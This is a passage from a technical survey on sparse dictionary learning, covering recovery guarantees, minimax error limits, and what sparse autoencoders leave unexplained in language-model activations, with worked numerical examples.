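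If the dictionary is not a tight frame, a tail shifts the atoms. Schnass generated 1,000 samples from two atoms in a plane, with a second coefficient of up to 0.6 times the code's length, and minimised the K-SVD objective with k = 1. This recovered perpendicular atoms correctly but placed correlated atoms too close together. The tail has 12 percent of the energy on average, and we calculate that with unlimited data, atoms 60 degrees apart would each move 3.6 degrees towards the other. If the tail had 1 percent of the energy, the shift would be 0.25 degrees. So in this example, a tail with random signs shifts the atoms roughly in proportion to its energy, and more data would not remove the shift.

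With N samples, Schnass proves that the local minimum of K-SVD's objective is within about m·N^(−1/4) of A for the worst atom, once N/log N is on the order of n·m³. By this bound, an error of 0.1 with 256 atoms would take about 4 × 10¹³ samples. In experiments with up to 32 atoms in 16 dimensions, the error fell faster, as N^(−1/2), and K-SVD gave the same error from a random start as from the true dictionary. For k above 1, the theorem covers only the objective, not the algorithm, because K-SVD's coding step may not find the best k atoms.

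### Algorithms that need no starting point

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm that avoids the problem of finding the right region by comparing samples in pairs. If two samples share no atoms and the dictionary is incoherent, their inner product is almost always below ½ in absolute value, with coefficients scaled so that active ones have magnitude at least 1. A larger value indicates that the samples share an atom. The algorithm links such pairs and looks for large, overlapping clusters, one for each atom. The samples in a cluster vary most along the direction of their common atom, so their top singular vector estimates it.

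Their main theorem covers k up to a small constant times the smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/(M log n). Without noise, the algorithm reaches any accuracy r with on the order of

(m²/k² + mk²)·log m + m·log m·log(1/r)

samples. For 256 atoms, k = 4 and r = 0.01, this is about 50,000 before the unknown constant, compared with 1.1 billion for the local-minimum theorem at n = 64. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the number by σ²/r². The codes must be exactly k-sparse, with mean-zero active coefficients whose magnitudes lie within a constant factor of each other, so a tail is excluded.

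Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, allow both a tail and far more active atoms. For a direction u and a fixed even power d, they average ⟨u, y⟩^d over the samples y. If u is close to an atom, ⟨u, y⟩ is usually small but occasionally large, so a high power has a large average. Suitably scaled, this average is close to the sum of ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d over all atoms aᵢ. Recovering the atoms from a noisy version of this sum is a hard non-convex problem. They solve it with the sum-of-squares method, a sequence of increasingly accurate convex relaxations.

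They replace exact sparsity with the requirement that two coefficients are rarely large together. If each coefficient is scaled so that its d-th power has mean 1, the mean of xᵢ^(d/2)·xⱼ^(d/2) must be at most a small number τ, which plays the role of k/m. The coefficients' signs must also be sufficiently random. High powers make small entries almost irrelevant. In the example with 40 entries of 1 and 4,056 of 0.01, a tail with random signs raises τ by only 2 percent for d = 4, and by less for larger d. If A has full rank, measurement noise can be counted as part of the tail, so it needs no separate treatment.

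The theorem requires no incoherence, only a limit on ‖A‖, but it guarantees only a fixed accuracy. For any chosen ε, every true atom has a recovered one whose squared cosine with it is at least 1 − ε. Barak and colleagues explain that exact recovery is impossible under such weak assumptions, and suggest using the result as a starting point for local methods. But with ε = 0.1, the guaranteed cosine is only about 0.95. If all 256 atoms have this cosine, the dictionary is about 5 away from A in the distance that Gribonval and colleagues use, far outside the region in the example, which had a radius of 0.021. A smaller ε narrows the gap but raises the exponent in the running time, and Barak and colleagues say that their algorithm is already efficient only in the asymptotic sense.

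| Result | Dense tail | Noise | Active atoms k | Samples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Only as noise | White, shorter than x_min/4 | μₖ ≤ 1/4, plus limits on k and the coefficients | n·m³ without noise | Local minimum at a distance proportional to λ |
| Schnass | Yes, if its l1 norm is small | White, very small | kM < 1/2 | N/log N of order n·m³ | Local minimum within m·N^(−1/4) |
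| Arora and colleagues | No | Gaussian | Up to order m^(2/5) and 1/(M log n) | (m²/k² + mk²)·log m, times σ²/r² with noise | Any r |
| Barak and colleagues | Yes | As part of the tail | Up to m^(1−δ) for any δ > 0 in polynomial time | Polynomial in n | Fixed squared cosine 1 − ε |

### Training a sparse autoencoder

SAE training differs from all of these methods. Some SAEs use the same squared error and l1 penalty as Gribonval and colleagues, but they compute the codes with an encoder instead of solving the lasso. Training can therefore fail to find A because of the encoder, even when the lasso objective has a minimum there.

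Cui and colleagues found that standard SAEs fully recover the true features only when these are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the training rule, and proved that the modified rule can recover the features.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, jointly analyse SAEs and several related networks. They assume that an activation is exactly Ax, with no noise or dense tail, and that the features are independent, nonnegative and each zero with a probability approaching 1. Two features are then almost never active together, so the loss is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each true atom. This sum is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each true atom presented alone.

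An SAE with more atoms than there are true features can do this with many different dictionaries, some of which contain no true atoms. For example, it can replace each true atom with two atoms on opposite sides of it, like the split atom in the fifth section. An l1 penalty would discourage this only slightly, since if each new atom has cosine 0.95 with the true one, the two coefficients add up to 1.05 instead of 1. An SAE that can activate only one atom at a time could not combine the two atoms, so the ambiguity depends on allowing more active atoms than the data contain.

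The true dictionary may not have the lowest loss. If the encoder also uses the true atoms, it responds weakly to every atom that is positively correlated with the active one. Tang and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a term proportional to M², which is small but not zero, whereas some wrong solutions have zero loss.

Training can also stall at a suboptimal solution. The smallest example has two perpendicular features and an SAE with two atoms. One atom is the average of the two features and responds to both, while the other never activates. The loss is 1, compared with 0 for the true dictionary, but a small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower it. As long as the second atom is inactive, no setting of the first gives a loss below 1. This helps explain why practitioners restart atoms that have stopped activating.

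Tang and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity by fixing some learned atoms to directions already known to be features. They report that this substantially improved recovery on synthetic data, where the true dictionary was known, and on activations from real networks.

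## What accuracy can no method beat?

The bounds so far limit the error of particular methods, or the distance between well-fitting solutions. They don't rule out a more accurate method. A lower limit on error can't hold for every code separately, because a method that always returns the same code has no error when that code is the true one. Statisticians therefore judge a method by its largest expected error over all k-sparse codes. The smallest such error that any method can achieve is called the minimax risk.

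The noise in this section is Gaussian with variance σ² in each dimension. The running example has 4,096 atoms of length 1, 40 of them active, in 768 dimensions, so the noise has length about 28σ. If the active coefficients are all 1 and the noise is 10 percent as long as the signal, σ is about 0.023.

### The error that remains when the support is known

Candès and Davenport (2011), in *How well can we estimate a sparse vector?*, first suppose that the support is known. Least squares then has the smallest worst-case expected squared error, which is σ² times the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the active atoms' inner-product matrix. Because the atoms have length 1, the eigenvalues add up to k and their inverses add up to at least k. The expected squared error is therefore at least kσ², or 40σ² in the example. With σ = 0.023, the root-mean-square error is at least 0.14, about 2 percent of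 the code's length.

They prove a similar limit for noise added to the code before the dictionary acts on it, as in noise folding. For any dictionary, the squared error is at least kσ₀²·m/n, where σ₀² is the variance of the noise in each coefficient. In the third section's example, where the tail behaved like noise of standard deviation 0.01, this gives a minimum error of 0.15 in the large coefficients. Least squares achieved this error, so no other dictionary with 768 dimensions could have avoided the loss.

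### Where k log(m/k) comes from

An unknown support makes the problem harder because there are many possible supports. The number of ways to choose k of m atoms lies between (m/k)^k and (em/k)^k, so its natural logarithm lies between k log(m/k) and k log(m/k) + k. In the example, k log(m/k) is 185 and the exact logarithm is 222. To identify the support, a method must extract about this much information from y.

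Candès and Davenport use this count to derive a lower limit on the error. They choose (m/k)^(k/4) codes at random, about 10²⁰ in the example. Each code has length ρ and k entries of equal magnitude, and any two codes are at least ρ/√2 apart. The measured signal comes from one of these codes, with noise added. If a method's estimate is less than half the minimum separation from the true code, the true code is the nearest one on the list, so a method that is always this accurate can always identify the code.

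Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can do this. With L equally likely codes,

probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log L,

where I is the information that y carries about the choice. I is at most the average of ‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²/(2σ²) over all pairs of codes. Since the codes are spread evenly over the atoms, their signals have an average squared length of about ρ², whatever the dictionary. The average squared distance between two signals is then at most about 2ρ², so I is at most about ρ²/σ².

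Here log L is (k/4)·log(m/k). As long as ρ² stays below about σ²·(k/8)·log(m/k), every method picks the wrong code at least half the time. Each wrong answer means a squared error of at least ρ²/8, so the expected squared error is at least ρ²/16. Taking the largest permitted ρ gives

expected squared error ≥ about (1/128)·σ²·k·log(m/k).

In the example, the logarithmic bound is only 1.4σ², far below the 40σ² that remains even when the support is known. It exceeds the simpler bound only when the dictionary has more than 10⁵⁵ atoms for each active atom. Candès and Davenport did not try to improve the constant, which is why they included the simpler bound. Their theorem establishes how the error grows, but its constant is too small to be useful at realistic sizes.

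*Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) gives a simpler proof that avoids the delicate choice of codes, and *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) improves the limit by a constant factor.

### A more realistic number

We can get a much higher floor by considering one coefficient at a time. Suppose each coefficient is independently 3σ with probability 40/4,096 and otherwise zero. If we know all the coefficients except one, we can subtract the contributions of the known atoms. This leaves a single useful number, the unknown coefficient plus noise of standard deviation σ. Even with this help, the best possible estimate has an expected squared error of about 0.045σ², which gives a floor of about 185σ² over all 4,096 coefficients.

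So for every dictionary with unit-length atoms, no method can have an average error below about 185σ² on these codes, which is more than four times the error with a known support. This bound nearly equals σ²·k·log(m/k) only by coincidence at this problem size. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) also avoids Fano's inequality, deriving one lower bound from the error with a known support and another from the difficulty of finding the support.

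The higher floor comes from weak codes, whose signals have less energy than the noise. A coefficient of 3σ is about as large as the largest noise value among thousands of inactive atoms. If the coefficients are 1 and σ is 0.023, each coefficient is about 44σ, and the relevant floor is the lower one, 40σ².

Candès and Davenport compare their limit with the squared error of l1 methods on Gaussian dictionaries, which is at most a constant times σ²·k·log m, given enough dimensions. Their limit contains log(m/k) instead of log m, which is 4.6 instead of 8.3 in the example. Apart from constants, then, l1 methods are nearly as good as any method can be in the worst case.

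### Choosing measurements along the way

In compressed sensing, random measurements seem inefficient because most of the sensing effort goes to coefficients that are zero. An adaptive scheme would use the first results to find the nonzero coefficients and then measure only those.

The possible gain looks large. Suppose we take 768 measurements, each a weighted sum of the coefficients with a weight vector of length at most 1. With random measurements, the squared error is at least about 213σ², even if we know the support when computing the estimate. If we knew the support before measuring, we could measure only its 40 coefficients, about 19 times each, and the squared error would be 2.1σ².

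*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that most of this gain is unattainable in the worst case. For codes whose active coefficients all equal (4/3)·σ√(m/n), or 3.1σ here, every adaptive scheme has an expected squared error of at least (4/27)·σ²·k·m/n, which is 32σ² in the example, or 15 times the ideal.

The proof treats each coefficient as a separate test of whether it is active. The squared weights of all measurements add up to at most n, so each of the m coefficients gets at most n/m on average, whatever order the measurements come in. If the active coefficients equal σ√(m/n), this is too little to detect them reliably. A scheme then uses up its measurements searching for them, and its estimated support still has at least k/2 errors on average.

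Adaptive measurement can help more when coefficients are stronger. In a simulation with one active coefficient among 512, Arias-Castro and colleagues used 64 measurements to find the coefficient and another 64 to estimate its value. The adaptive schemes did about as well as a nonadaptive one until the coefficient reached a critical size, above which their error fell quickly towards the best possible value.

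Adaptivity can also help when the measurements are noiseless but the code has a tail. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2012) reports that for errors in the l2 norm, adaptive schemes can replace the factor log(m/k) in the number of measurements with log log(m/k). In the example, this lowers the factor from 4.6 to 1.5.

### Dimensions needed for codes with a tail

The third section gave a counting argument that a fixed dictionary needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions to keep the l1 error within a constant factor C of the tail's l1 norm for every code. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that the same bound holds when the dictionary is drawn at random, even if the method only has to succeed with probability 3/4 on each code.

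The counting argument doesn't carry over, because random tails are too easy to handle. A tail drawn uniformly from all vectors with a bounded l1 norm usually has a small l2 norm. A number of dimensions proportional to k, without the logarithmic factor, is then enough to identify the large part of the code, as Do Ba and colleagues show.

The proof therefore uses harder codes, built from about log m layers. Each layer is a k-sparse pattern that stores on the order of k log(m/k) bits and is larger in magnitude than the layer below by a constant factor. A good approximation reveals the top layer, because the layers below it form a small tail. Subtracting the top layer's contribution from y and approximating again reveals the next layer, and so on. The whole code stores on the order of k·log(m/k)·log m bits. Each entry of y can carry only about log m bits at the relevant precision, so y needs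 on the order of k log(m/k) entries.

The full proof needs an extra step, because the method may fail with probability 1/4 on each code and the failures could add up over the layers. For this step, Do Ba and colleagues reduce the task to a known communication problem in which the receiver has to recover only one bit.

The theorem's explicit constant for fixed dictionaries is again small. For C = 2, the bound requires only 31 dimensions in the example, fewer than the 2k = 80 that exactly sparse codes already need to be unique. But as m grows with k fixed, the theorem rules out any scheme whose number of dimensions depends only on k. By contrast, someone who can see the code can store its k largest entries and their positions in only 2k numbers.

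### Finding the exact support

*Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) applies Fano's inequality directly to supports. It considers the easiest case, where all active coefficients equal a known value x_min and only their positions are unknown. For Gaussian dictionaries rescaled to atoms of length about 1, no method reliably recovers the support if x_min is below a constant times σ√(log(m/k)). Adding dimensions doesn't relax this condition, because an atom of length 1 contributes the same total energy however many dimensions it is spread over.

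In the running example, identifying the support takes 222 nats of information, the logarithm of the exact number of possible supports, and y provides at most about k·x_min²/(2σ²). If x_min is below about 2.4σ, every method gets the support wrong at least half the time. The lasso results in the fourth section require x_min to be at least 4.1σ times a constant above 1. So some requirement on the smallest coefficient is unavoidable, and the lasso's requirement isn't far from the limit unless its unspecified constant is large.

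Wainwright also proves that, for large problems, trying every set of k atoms succeeds if n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k) and x_min exceeds a constant times σ√(log(m − k)). When k is much smaller than m, the lasso needs the same number of dimensions up to a constant factor. When k is a fixed fraction of m and the signal is strong enough, the exhaustive search needs only a constant multiple of m dimensions, whereas the lasso needs 2k·log(m − k). If a tenth of the atoms are active, the lasso needs more dimensions than there are atoms once m exceeds 165. Wainwright left open whether any efficient method could close this gap.

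*Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements* (2025) explains such limits by treating the support as a message and y as the output of a noisy channel. If the noise is 10 percent as long as the signal, each dimension carries at most ½·log(101), or 2.3, units of information. The support's 222 units therefore require at least 96 dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the capacity is eight times what the message requires, so a failure to find the support would not be due to a lack of information.

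*The Price of Sparsity* (2025) describes a sharp threshold for dense random dictionaries with k much smaller than m. Below the threshold, no method can recover any fixed fraction of the support, and just above it, an exhaustive search recovers the whole support.

### Decoding in a single step

An SAE's encoder is more limited than the methods above because it computes each coefficient from one inner product, an offset and a simple nonlinear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder can't match optimal sparse recovery on all k-sparse codes.

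Suppose the encoder is exact for every code with two active atoms. While both are active, the output for atom i must rise one for one with its own coefficient and stay the same when the other coefficient changes. The encoder's direction for atom i therefore has inner product 1 with atom i and 0 with every other atom. The matrix of these inner products is the m × m identity, which has rank m. Vectors in n dimensions can only produce a matrix of rank n or less, so the encoder cannot be exact in this way when m > n.

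This obstacle disappears when only one atom is active, which fits the earlier result that SAEs can recover extremely sparse features. The proof in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product. At most 2n vectors in n dimensions can satisfy that condition, so a dictionary in 768 dimensions could have at most 1,536 atoms.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study linear decoders that must recover every coefficient to within ε, for all k-sparse codes with entries between −1 and 1. They prove that such a decoder needs at least order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions for fixed ε, and that order k²·log m is enough. The k² factor arises because interference from the k active atoms can add up, so each must contribute less than about ε/k. They extend the lower bound to decoders that add an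 offset and an activation function and only have to decide whether a feature is on or off.

The coherence bounds in the second section also hold only for k up to order √n. For methods that optimise the code for each signal, this limit comes from the proof, but for a one-step decoder it is nearly unavoidable in the worst case.

The theorem doesn't apply at the size of the running example. It requires ε to exceed k^(3/2)·√(5/m). With 40 active atoms out of 4,096, that threshold is 8.8, but no coefficient is larger than 1. For ε = 0.5, the condition holds only up to k = 5.

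*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) uses these formulas, with the unknown constants set to 1, to estimate that representing a million concepts, 100 of them active, takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear decoding and 20,000 with linear decoding. In the paper's synthetic experiments, solving the lasso for each signal with the true dictionary recovered new combinations of concepts almost perfectly at every scale tested. SAEs failed on the same task, and replacing their encoder with the lasso while keeping their dictionary didn't match the results from the true dictionary. The main obstacle in these experiments was therefore a wrong dictionary, not a limit on information.

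### When the dictionary is unknown

In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) apply the same argument to dictionaries. They choose many dictionaries that are well separated from each other and ask how well a learner can distinguish them using N noisy samples. To make the calculation tractable, they let the learner see the true codes. The resulting limit also applies to learners that don't see the codes, since they have less information.

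Let d be the distance between two dictionaries, measured as in the previous section. If each sample uses k atoms chosen at random, with independent mean-zero coefficients of variance v, the two dictionaries' signals for the same code differ by an average squared length of (k/m)·v·d². N samples therefore provide information proportional to N·(k/m)·v·d²/σ². The dictionaries themselves have m(n − 1) degrees of freedom, so the logarithm of the number of candidates can be proportional to m(n − 1). The two quantities balance when d² is of order

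m² / (N·SNR),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal's expected energy divided by the noise's, here kv/(nσ²). At a fixed SNR the limit doesn't depend on k.

The constants in their general theorem give a minimax squared error of at least about m²/(3,200·N·SNR) for large N. The bound printed in their corollary for sparse codes is twice as large, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If the codes were known, least squares would have an error of about m²/(N·SNR) for large N, so the proven bound is too low by a factor of about 3,200.

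At an SNR of 100, where the noise is 10 percent as long as the signal, the theorem requires only 128 samples for a root-mean-square atom error of 0.01. Each atom would be active in one or two of those samples on average, and more than a quarter of the atoms would probably never appear. For every atom to appear at least once takes about (m/k)·log m, or 850, samples. Least squares with known codes needs about 410,000 to reach that error.

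For a fixed accuracy per atom, the lower limit on the number of samples N grows only as m/SNR, because the total error over all atoms may grow with m. Jung and colleagues conclude that N has to grow as m², but the square appears only because they hold that total fixed. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which applies dictionary learning to neural network embeddings, repeats their conclusion.

If the active coefficients are Gaussian and the SNR is low, Jung and colleagues prove another bound, which scales as 1/SNR². Here they reveal only the supports to the learner, who also has to estimate the coefficients from very noisy samples. In the running example, this bound exceeds the general one only when the SNR is below about 0.00003.

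A squared error of order m²/(N·SNR) is attainable in one special case. The dictionary must be square and already known to lie very close to the identity, the active coefficients must be 1 or −1, and σ must be at most 0.4. The method rounds each entry of y to −1, 0 or 1 to get the codes, then estimates each atom by averaging the samples in which it appears, with the appropriate signs. When the SNR is low, its squared error is at most about 4m²/(N·SNR), which has the same form as the lower limit but is almost 13,000 times as large. When the SNR is high, the bound stops falling at about 4m²/N, because the other active atoms add randomness to each average even without noise.

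For overcomplete dictionaries, no such match exists in general. The local-minimum theorem in the previous section needs about n·m³ samples. There is a similar gap for structured dictionaries. *Learning Mixtures of Separable Dictionaries for Tensor Data* (2019) finds that its upper bound exceeds a known lower bound by a factor of order m, and says that either or both bounds may be loose. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) proves a newer lower bound for dictionaries with a rank constraint, again by reducing learning to a choice among hypotheses.

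### How much of the pessimism is unavoidable?

The table compares how many dimensions different results require for 4,096 atoms with 40 active. The last three rows are for Gaussian dictionaries and use large-problem formulas as approximations.

| Requirement | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Lower limit of Do Ba and colleagues for codes with a tail, C = 2 | 31 |
| Unique codes, exactly sparse and without noise | 80 |
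| Exact support by any method, noise 10 percent as long as the signal | 96 |
| Lasso finds a typical support, coefficients large enough | 665 |
| Restricted isometry guarantee for l1 minimisation, every support | 7,700 |
| Coherence guarantee for the sparsest code | 208,000 |

The last two numbers exceed 4,096, so by these estimates no overcomplete Gaussian dictionary of this size qualifies. Much of the difference from the lasso's 665 comes from covering every support, but some of it is an artifact of the proofs.

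No method can avoid an error proportional to the noise. For random noise, the unavoidable error is about √k·σ. The extra logarithm is unavoidable only for codes with coefficients near the noise level. The simplex dictionary in the second section shows that the coherence bound can be exact for noise in the worst direction.

Tails also limit accuracy, though much less than the uniform bound suggests. In the third section's example, the tail had length 0.64. For any dictionary of this size, some tail of that length gives exactly the same signal as one extra atom with a coefficient of at least 1.3. The two codes are at least 1.5 apart, so every method has an error of at least 0.7 on one of them. The uniform bound on the error was at least 20, but it also covers tails with the same l1 norm but greater length.

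For dictionaries, the largest uncertainty is the number of samples needed. The local-minimum theorem requires 5 × 10¹³, about 100 million times the 410,000 that least squares needs when the codes are known. Some of this gap may be unavoidable when the codes are unknown, but no lower bound yet shows how much.

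## What do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in language-model activations?

The theorems treat the noise level η as known. For a sparse autoencoder, we can measure only the reconstruction error, which combines noise with the effects of missing atoms, wrong coefficients and anything in the activation that a sparse code cannot express.

### How large is the error?

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses this measure. Its SAEs have 16,000 to a million atoms, with about 10 to 150 active on each token (a word or piece of a word). For the 1B model, the error falls as the dictionary grows and as more atoms become active. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), another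 recent collection, have 32,000 to 128,000 atoms, with 50 or 100 active.

The error also varies a lot between layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the older Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, with about 16,000 atoms and roughly 100 active, left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22. The prompts came from specific tasks, so the errors on ordinary text may differ.

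Some much lower figures for unexplained variance are misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. These massive activations can put nearly all the variance along the first principal component, so an SAE that reproduces this component well gets a good score however poorly it reproduces the other directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple correction. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, the fraction of variance unexplained in the other directions is the overall unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w.

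SAEs with 64 active atoms and four atoms per dimension, trained on the middle layers of several models, missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. Their error was typically 35 to 57 percent as long as the part of the activation outside that component. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs missed 0.04 percent of the total variance but 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. For GPT-2, the two figures were 0.4 and about 14 percent. These SAEs were fairly small and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so better ones may exist. In Gemma Scope 2, excluding the first component only about doubles the unexplained fraction.

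### Does a larger dictionary remove it?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fitted a formula to SAEs of different sizes at one layer of GPT-4:

error ≈ C(k)·m^(−p(k)) + floor(k).

Here m is the number of atoms and k the number active. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the floor remains.

Rare features are enough to explain the first term, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs on a share of tokens proportional to i^(−1−α), and each atom can represent one feature. The best SAE with m atoms then learns the m most common features. Its error comes from the features it misses and is proportional to m^(−α), so it approaches zero as m grows. With α = 0.5, four times as many atoms halve the error.

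It is harder to establish that the floor is real. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to tell a floor from a slow decline, so they fitted the formula without a floor at those layers. They could fit a floor at only six layers, and even there it is an extrapolation beyond the largest SAE trained. The fits show that the error falls at different rates in different layers, so the rate found for GPT-4 is not universal.

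### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the SAE's error. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The functions predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was lower for SAEs with more atoms or more active atoms. The squared length of the error was easier to predict. The paper's headline figure is over 90 percent of its variation, and most SAEs were between 70 and 95 percent, with lower values in the first and last few layers.

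If a sparse autoencoder lacks an atom perpendicular to all the others, its error contains the activation's projection onto that atom. This projection is a linear function of the activation, so a missing atom can make the error predictable. Wrong coefficients on learned atoms usually produce a nonlinear error, because the encoder switches atoms on and off.

Engels and colleagues use this difference to split the error into three parts. The nonlinear error is the part that the best linear function fails to predict. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, provided the number of active atoms is fixed. The total error falls towards a fitted floor above this constant. They attribute the error above the floor to absent features, which a larger SAE would learn. The gap between the floor and the nonlinear error is linear error that would remain however large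 the dictionary became.

They interpret the split with a model in which each activation is a sparse combination of atoms plus a dense part. The SAE misses the dense part and the rarer atoms, and introduces errors of its own. In this model, the missed atoms and the dense part are mostly linear, and the introduced error is mostly nonlinear. To test the method, they treated SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before encoding, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added afterwards.

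The method failed on sums of random vectors, and we can calculate why. Suppose the absent features make up a share f of the variance and, like the learned ones, point in all directions equally. The best linear function of the activation then predicts only a share f of their variance, because it cannot separate them from the rest of the activation. The unpredicted part is f(1 − f) of the total variance, which agrees with the parabola that Engels and colleagues found. So absent features can also appear as nonlinear error. If they made up all of the nonlinear error, it would shrink with a larger dictionary (from 21 to 16 percent of the variance as f falls from 30 to 20 percent), but in Gemma's middle layers it hardly changes.

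Larger SAEs also fail on the same text as smaller ones. Multiplying a token's error under a small SAE by a constant gives a good prediction of its error under a larger one. As the SAE grows, the linear part of the error shrinks, while the nonlinear part stays about the same on each token.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, the linear and the nonlinear, to see whether they contain sparse features. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear part and 59 percent of the nonlinear part unexplained, and the atoms from the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. The difference is modest, and the nonlinear part evidently has some structure that a sparse code can capture.

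Both parts of the error affect the language model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part back reversed a share of this increase roughly proportional to that part's size. They also cite Gurnee's finding that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same length. Later work found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another.

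### Atoms that are active on most inputs

Some SAE atoms are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, even though training is supposed to produce atoms that are rarely active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call an atom dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. To test whether dense atoms are an artifact of training, they removed the subspace spanned by these atoms from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result. It learned almost no dense atoms. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms, the new SAE still learned many dense ones.

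Dense atoms often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair has a mutual coherence near 1, so theorems that require low coherence do not apply. Treating the pair as one atom with a signed coefficient would avoid this problem.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense atoms represent:

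- the token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text
- whether the token is a content word, such as a noun or verb
- the first letter of the next token, which accounts for 20 percent of the dense atoms at layer 25
- directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which control how confident the model is (40 percent at layer 25)
- the first principal component
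- the current topic of the text.

The topic atoms may not have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues steered the model along opposite pairs of these atoms and used another model to judge which atom's examples each continuation resembled. The judgment was uncertain in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. One direction may therefore represent whatever the text is currently about, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a single abstract meaning.

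They explained less than half of the dense atoms. They also caution that the atoms may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions, because atoms that are nearly always active together can be mixed without harming the reconstruction. The rotated pairs in the fifth section had the same problem.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues use a separate linear path to reproduce the dense part of the activation. This path compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, while the SAE handles the rest. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the number of dense atoms by up to 84 percent and made concepts easier to detect from a few atoms.

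The path mostly carried the top principal components and a few outlier coordinates. Removing what it carried multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components multiplied it by 2.8, even though the two subspaces were nearly identical. Small differences between subspaces can therefore have a large effect on cross-entropy, though some of the increase may also come from giving the model activations unlike any it normally produces. Removing the 787 ordinary SAE atoms best aligned with the path multiplied cross-entropy by only 2.9, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence that sparse dictionaries redundantly encode what the path carried.

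### Is density partly an artefact of training?

The number of dense atoms depends on how the SAE is trained. McDougall and colleagues eliminated all atoms active on more than 10 percent of tokens by adding a penalty for frequent activity. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found many dense atoms when 512 atoms could be active at once, and some when the limit was 256. With so many active atoms, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on almost every token. The scaling formula also begins to fail in this range.

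These results are compatible with the retraining experiment. Every token has a position in its sentence, however the SAE represents it. One pair of atoms can represent position on every token, or many atoms can each cover a small range of positions and rarely be active. A frequency penalty favours the second solution, or leaves position in the reconstruction error. So the activations contain quantities that are always present, while training affects how many atoms represent them and how often each atom is active. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense atoms are just noisy mixtures of sparse features.

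### Four models of the residue

The part of an activation that a sparse code misses could be independent noise, a flat tail of weak features, a dense low-rank component or curved structure. The table compares the error expected from each with what Engels and colleagues measured.

| Model | Can a linear function predict it? | Does its length vary between tokens? | Effect of more atoms, k fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
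| Independent noise | Mainly in directions with little signal | Hardly | None |
| Flat tail of weak features | Mainly in directions with little signal | Hardly, if the tail has a constant size | Little |
| Low-rank dense part | Yes, if sparse atoms barely overlap with it | Yes | None once the SAE has learned it |
| Curved structure | In part | Yes | Slow decline |
| Measured in Gemma 2, middle layers | About half | Yes, predictably | Linear part shrinks, nonlinear part stays |

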